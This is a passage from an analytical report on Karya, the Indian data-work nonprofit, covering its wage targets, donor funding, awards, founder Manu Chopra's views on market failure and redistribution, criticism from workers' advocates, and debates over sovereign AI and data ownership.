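The second trial with J-PAL is probably *Jobs of the Future and Gender Norms in India*, which Bhowmick (2025) registered and J-PAL funds. It tests whether the content of the tasks can change workers' views. Bhowmick planned to divide 1,230 workers into three equal groups for a month of reading, transcription and image labelling. The first group gets material that challenges ideas such as the male breadwinner, but isn't told its purpose. The second gets similar material with an explanation of its purpose, and the third gets neutral material. Bhowmick also planned to ask about attitudes and to see whether men would refer their wives to Karya for work. The registry still listed the experiment as unfinished at the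 end of July 2026, and there are no results yet.

Karya's 2023 report mentions two trials with "MIT/JPAL and Stanford". Bhowmick's trial cannot be the second, because Bhowmick designed it only in late 2024. Jalota ran a Stanford trial of phone work in Mumbai at about the right time, but its registration, *What works for her* (2023), names a different app and does not mention Karya.

### From 100 million people to $100 million

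In 2023 Chopra wanted Karya to reach 100 million people by 2030, but it lacked the clients to do so. He told Time that finding workers was not the obstacle, since millions would want the job and more than 200 local nonprofits could sign them up.

The market was never large enough for that goal. The Mulago Foundation estimates that the world spends about $5 billion a year on labelling data for AI. If Karya won every contract and paid all the money to workers, 100 million people would each get $50 a year. In 2025, Chopra said that spending on AI datasets already exceeded $17 billion a year, but Time had reported $17 billion as a forecast for 2030.

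By March 2025 Chopra was aiming for 1 million workers within about three years. The DRK Foundation gives a three-year goal of 2 million people and $20 million in payments across India and Africa, an average of only $10 each. Karya's current plan, which it drew up with the consultancy Bridgespan, sets targets for payments instead of the number of workers. It aims to pay $100 million in wages in India by 2030 and to help other organisations pay $1 billion through its platform. This is a better target because Karya can't meet it by spreading the same amount of work across more people.

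Karya is also far from its target of paying a total of $100 million in wages by the end of 2030. It paid $1.29 million between January and July 2025, a record for the organisation, and about $1.2 million between the end of that year and July 2026. To reach the target, it would have to pay around $21 million a year, roughly ten times its recent rate.

Donors have covered much of the cost so far. The Gates grant and a $1 million grant from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, total $3.1 million, about as much as Karya's workers had earned altogether by the end of 2025. Some of the Gates money went to wages, and the grants also paid for software and datasets that others can use. Chopra hopes that Karya will need no donations within a few years. Like the wage target, this would require far more paid work from clients.

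## Public recognition and public views

In January 2023 Time reported on the Kenyans who had worked on ChatGPT for Sama, and Chopra responded in a series of tweets that Karya could pay its workers 20 times the minimum wage "and still be a sustainable organization". The reporter, Billy Perrigo, had never heard of Karya. He travelled to Karnataka that spring, spent two days with workers there, and wrote Time's July cover story about them.

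Perrigo liked much of what he saw, but wrote that the model "could collapse if philanthropic funding dries up", since grants were paying the full-time staff. That is a fair objection to calling the model "sustainable". He also told Chopra that the villagers would need far more work for it to change their lives. Chopra replied that the tuberculosis recordings were only the beginning and that transcription work for a government language project would follow.

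On 7 September 2023, Time named Chopra to its first TIME100 AI list. Sam Jacobs, in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023), wrote that the magazine's journalists had taken recommendations from dozens of sources and cut hundreds of nominations to 100. They wanted industry leaders, outsiders working on the ethics of AI, and innovators using it to address social problems, the last of which best describes Chopra.

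Time's entry on Chopra credits him with paying at least $5 an hour, paying workers again whenever a company licenses their data, and collecting data in Indian languages neglected during the AI boom. The entry adds little independent assessment of Karya because it reuses quotations from the cover story and leaves out Perrigo's doubts.

### Fellowships, prizes and lists

The TIME100 AI list and "Forbes' 30 Top Indian Minds in AI" bring publicity but no grant. The Skoll Foundation's biography of Chopra mentions the Forbes list without a date.

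His other honours come with funding. Echoing Green made him a Global Fellow in 2023. It gave each of its 2024 fellows $80,000 over 18 months, and his award was probably similar. He is also a Social Entrepreneur of the Draper Richards Kaplan Foundation, which he was listing among Karya's donors by March 2025.

The Elevate Prize is the largest of Chopra's awards for which a figure is available. The Elevate Prize Foundation (2026) announced ten winners on 17 February 2026, each of whom receives an unrestricted $300,000 over two years, with $250,000 for the winner's organisation and $50,000 for personal wellbeing. Four of the ten already had the backing of Draper Richards Kaplan, according to DRK Foundation's *Four DRK Entrepreneurs Named 2026 Elevate Prize Winners* (2026). One of the four, Utkarsh Saxena, represents Adalat AI, which is working with Karya on Anthropic's tests. The field is small,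 and a new award may partly reflect earlier ones.

The biographies published with these honours largely repeat one text. Echoing Green, the Singapore FinTech Festival and the INK conference all used an older version, which describes Chopra as "tackling extreme poverty" and Karya as a "transformative AI collective". INK added the claim about moving 100,000 people out of extreme poverty. The Skoll Foundation and the Elevate Prize use a newer version with a more modest description, "earning and learning opportunities". Agreement between these pages is weak evidence, because they probably all draw on Chopra or Karya. Elevate's page has two press profiles and no data under the heading "Impact in action".

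### Are low wages a market failure?

"The wages that exist right now are a failure of the market," Chopra told Time in 2023. He said Karya is a nonprofit because "you can't solve a market failure in the market".

In economics, a market failure occurs when something, such as missing information, stops buyers and sellers from reaching a better bargain. Low pay alone is not a market failure, because wages will be low even in a normally working market if many people want work and few employers offer it. Chopra's stories contain two examples of market failure. The men labelling images in Mumbai didn't know what their data sold for, so they could not bargain over it. Clients usually cannot see how a data company treats its workers. Chopra called for better-informed buyers when he told Time that Karya needed "large-scale awareness that most data companies are unethical".

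He has since become warmer towards markets, though not towards the companies that sell data. In March 2025 he told Samarthya-Howard that several data companies take in more than $1 billion a year while some of their workers make as little as $0.30 an hour. "If they can get away with it, they will," he said. But he also advised other nonprofits to seek income from the market or government where they could do so without compromising their work. These positions are consistent if he objects to who keeps the margin. A client can pay Karya the same price it would pay a commercial rival, and more of the money reaches the workers because no owner takes a profit. Donors also cover some costs that a rival would pay out of its margin.

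Sama's late founder defended low pay differently in 2018, telling the BBC that higher wages could disrupt local economies. Perrigo found that many data workers resented this argument because they thought it was convenient for their employers. But the argument has some merit, since a full-time job at Karya's rates would give Chandrika, the teacher in Karnataka, good reason to leave the classroom. Karya's work has mostly been too brief to have this effect.

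The problem may also shrink if AI companies need less simple data and more expert data. Perrigo (2025), in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, disputed an essay that predicted the end of low-paid data work. If the essay is right, Karya would also lose its easiest tasks. It also offers harder ones, and NDTV reported in 2026 that its most technical work paid up to $25 an hour.

### Redistribution and rights

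Chopra wants more than fair pay. He told Time, "Wealth is power, and we want to redistribute wealth to the communities ..." He said that data work, "if done right", was the quickest way to move millions of people out of poverty. Two years later he warned that AI would create trillions of dollars for rich people and could repeat the unequal history of the internet.

Chopra explains his views partly by his own luck. He told Time that he was "a product of irrational compassion" from nonprofits, schools and the government, which are supposed to help everyone but don't. His family sometimes struggled to afford food, and he describes money as "a cushion from reality" that Karya should give to as many people as possible.

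By January 2026, Karya's workers had earned about $24 each on average, which provides little financial security. These earnings are also income rather than lasting wealth. The closest thing to wealth in Karya's model is the right to royalties, which has value only when another client wants the same data.

Joan Kinyua, founding president of the Data Labelers Association of Kenya, focuses on workers' rights. In a 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, she described people working 18 hours a day without medical cover, and others who were not paid for a month's work and had nobody to complain to. She asked for normal hours, holidays, fair pay and an end to arbitrary account closures. She was speaking about the industry as a whole and did not mention Karya.

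Kinyua and Chopra agree on much. Kinyua objects that the public thinks "AI is magic" and never sees the people behind it. Chopra asked Samarthya-Howard why the world's 5 million data workers don't count as AI builders, when nothing in the field could happen without them.

Kinyua and Karya disagree about what kind of job data work is. Kinyua complains that companies treat it as a stepping stone, although people have been doing it for at least ten years, and that this excuses poor conditions. Karya tells its workers that the job is temporary and supplementary, which is honest and may be all that a student or a farmer wants. But a high hourly rate gives little security to someone who comes to rely on the work. Karya's newer plan for steady work would partly address Kinyua's complaint.

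Karya drew up a code of conduct in 2025 with the Aapti Institute, which also helped to produce the series in which Kinyua's interview appeared. The code covers pay, informed consent, complaints and transparency. Karya reports that it has begun using the code to review its own practices, but it has not published results from those reviews in its annual report.

### Employing the people AI should serve

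Chopra told Samarthya-Howard that anyone who wants to build inclusive AI has to employ the people it is meant to include. "It's literally as simple as that," he said, and he repeated the line to NDTV almost word for word in February 2026. The argument joins his two aims, because the same payment supports a poor family and buys data from people AI would otherwise serve badly. It also treats speaking one's own language as a qualification, since, as he put it, "no one speaks their own language incorrectly".

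The argument is strong for speech. A recogniser needs training on the accents of the people who will use it, and in the Microsoft study the program accepted many more recordings from Amale after training on similar speech. But hiring people does not by itself give them a say in the result, and a biased sentence adds bias to the data even when it is read in a local accent. The villagers in Karnataka read sentences that others had written, and in the Gates Foundation's project Kalika Bali designed the prompts to reduce gender bias.

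Most of the villagers Perrigo met knew little about AI. Karya's staff had found it most effective to tell them they were "teaching the computer to speak Kannada". One man, Siddaraju, did not know what AI was but said he would be proud if a computer could speak his language. Kinyua, by contrast, wants to know whom she is working for and what the technology will do, and to discuss it with the people building it. Karya comes closer to that in its evaluation projects, where people supply their own questions and judge the answers.

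Good pay may also produce good data, as Bali argued when she told Time of Karya's error rate of under 1%. Apart from her unpaid seat on Karya's oversight board, there are two reasons for caution:

- The figure probably describes data after checking. In the Microsoft typing study, matching two people's answers removed about two-thirds of the errors.
- Karya also pays a bonus for accuracy. Workers may be careful because of the bonus and the checks, and might be just as careful at a lower basic rate.

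A trial could settle the second point by paying people different basic rates for the same task while keeping the bonus the same. Neither of Karya's known trials with J-PAL was designed to do this.

### Technology, growth and *thairaav*

Chopra says he began as a "techno-utopian", and in 2025 he called himself "a recovering technoholic", a phrase he takes from Kentaro Toyama. He cited Toyama's book *Geek Heresy* for the view that technology amplifies human intent but cannot replace it, a view he had already expressed as a student. His example was the pilot in which one man's relatives took most of the 100 places. The app worked well, but the jobs it offered went to the people who were already best connected.

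Later in the same interview, however, Chopra said that Karya had opened referrals on its app and that "every person refers 50 people". Referrals spread through families and friends, as the message in that pilot did. They may do less harm now because the people making them are more varied and Karya can still set quotas. Women made up 58.1% of Karya's workforce in January 2026, slightly below the 60% Chopra had called a minimum.

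Chopra advocates *thairaav*, a term from Indian classical music that he translates as a mixture of "pause" and "thoughtful impact". He told Time that it means stopping at every step to ask whether something is right for the community, and that Silicon Valley's "move fast and break things" culture lacks it. His best example of it is Karya's decision to turn down content moderation work.

Perrigo found Chopra's idea of stopping to think at every step compelling, but noted that Chopra also wanted to reach 100 million people by 2030. Chopra replied that Karya was short of work, not workers, which explains how it could grow but not how it could keep pausing as it did. In March 2025 he said that Karya had employed 25 people the year before, would have 120 within two months and would reach 660 in a year. An organisation that grows its staff 26-fold in about two years will find it hard to keep pausing,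 however sincerely its founder believes in doing so.

### Sovereign AI and who owns the models

The day after the Elevate announcement, Chopra spoke on a panel in Delhi about whether AI should be "sovereign", which usually means under a country's own control. NDTV reported that he defined sovereignty as making world-class models and "making sure they work in all of these languages and contexts". He said India has over 19,000 dialects.

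That number is the raw count of names people gave for their mother tongue in the 2011 census. Officials merged different spellings and duplicates, which reduced it to 1,369. Even that is far more than the 70 languages in which Karya had built datasets by early 2026.

Chopra's definition is mostly about whether AI is useful to Indians, so an American model that worked well in every Indian dialect would meet much of it. Other speakers were more concerned with who controls AI. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wanted sovereignty for individuals as well as governments. Siddharth Bhatia of the start-up Puch AI argued that India also needs its own means of distributing AI. Speakers also discussed a warning from Amitabh Kant, a former head of the government think tank NITI Aayog, that foreign companies give away tools, collect Indian data through them and then sell better models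 back to India.

In *Data Rich*, the journalist Karen Hao (2026) takes Kant's position further, arguing that calling poor countries "data rich" invites wealthy ones to extract their data as they once extracted other resources. She criticizes the AI industry, not Karya, but her criticism applies to Time's presentation of Karya's work as a chance for hundreds of millions of Indians to profit from a scarce asset, their mother tongue.

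Hao's alternative is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio nonprofit in New Zealand. It had decades of recordings and built its own speech recogniser to transcribe them for people learning Māori. It consulted its community throughout and promised never to give the data to large technology companies. Karya sells data to such companies, and it helped make the Vaani recordings free to everyone, including those companies.

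Refusing to sell is easier for a broadcaster with an archive than for Chandrika, who had 184 rupees ($2.25) in the bank before she started. By refusing, she would have given up a month's pay, and AI companies might have gone on neglecting Kannada. Some of Karya's projects are also close to what Hao recommends. The tuberculosis system was for a health charity, and in late 2025 Karya began work with the Maharashtra government on a voice assistant for tribal languages in one district.

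Ownership of the models is a harder problem for Chopra's talk of redistribution. Adrienne Williams and Milagros Miceli, writing for the Social Science Research Council in 2023, argued that AI had so far rested on "the exploitation of workers and users around the world". Karya's wages address part of that criticism, but its royalties come from reselling data and give workers no share in what a model earns. Anthropic plans to use the results of its work with Karya to improve future models for speakers of Indian languages and for businesses in India. The workers who judged the answers will have been paid for their time, while those speakers may get a better assistant and Anthropic may get more customers.
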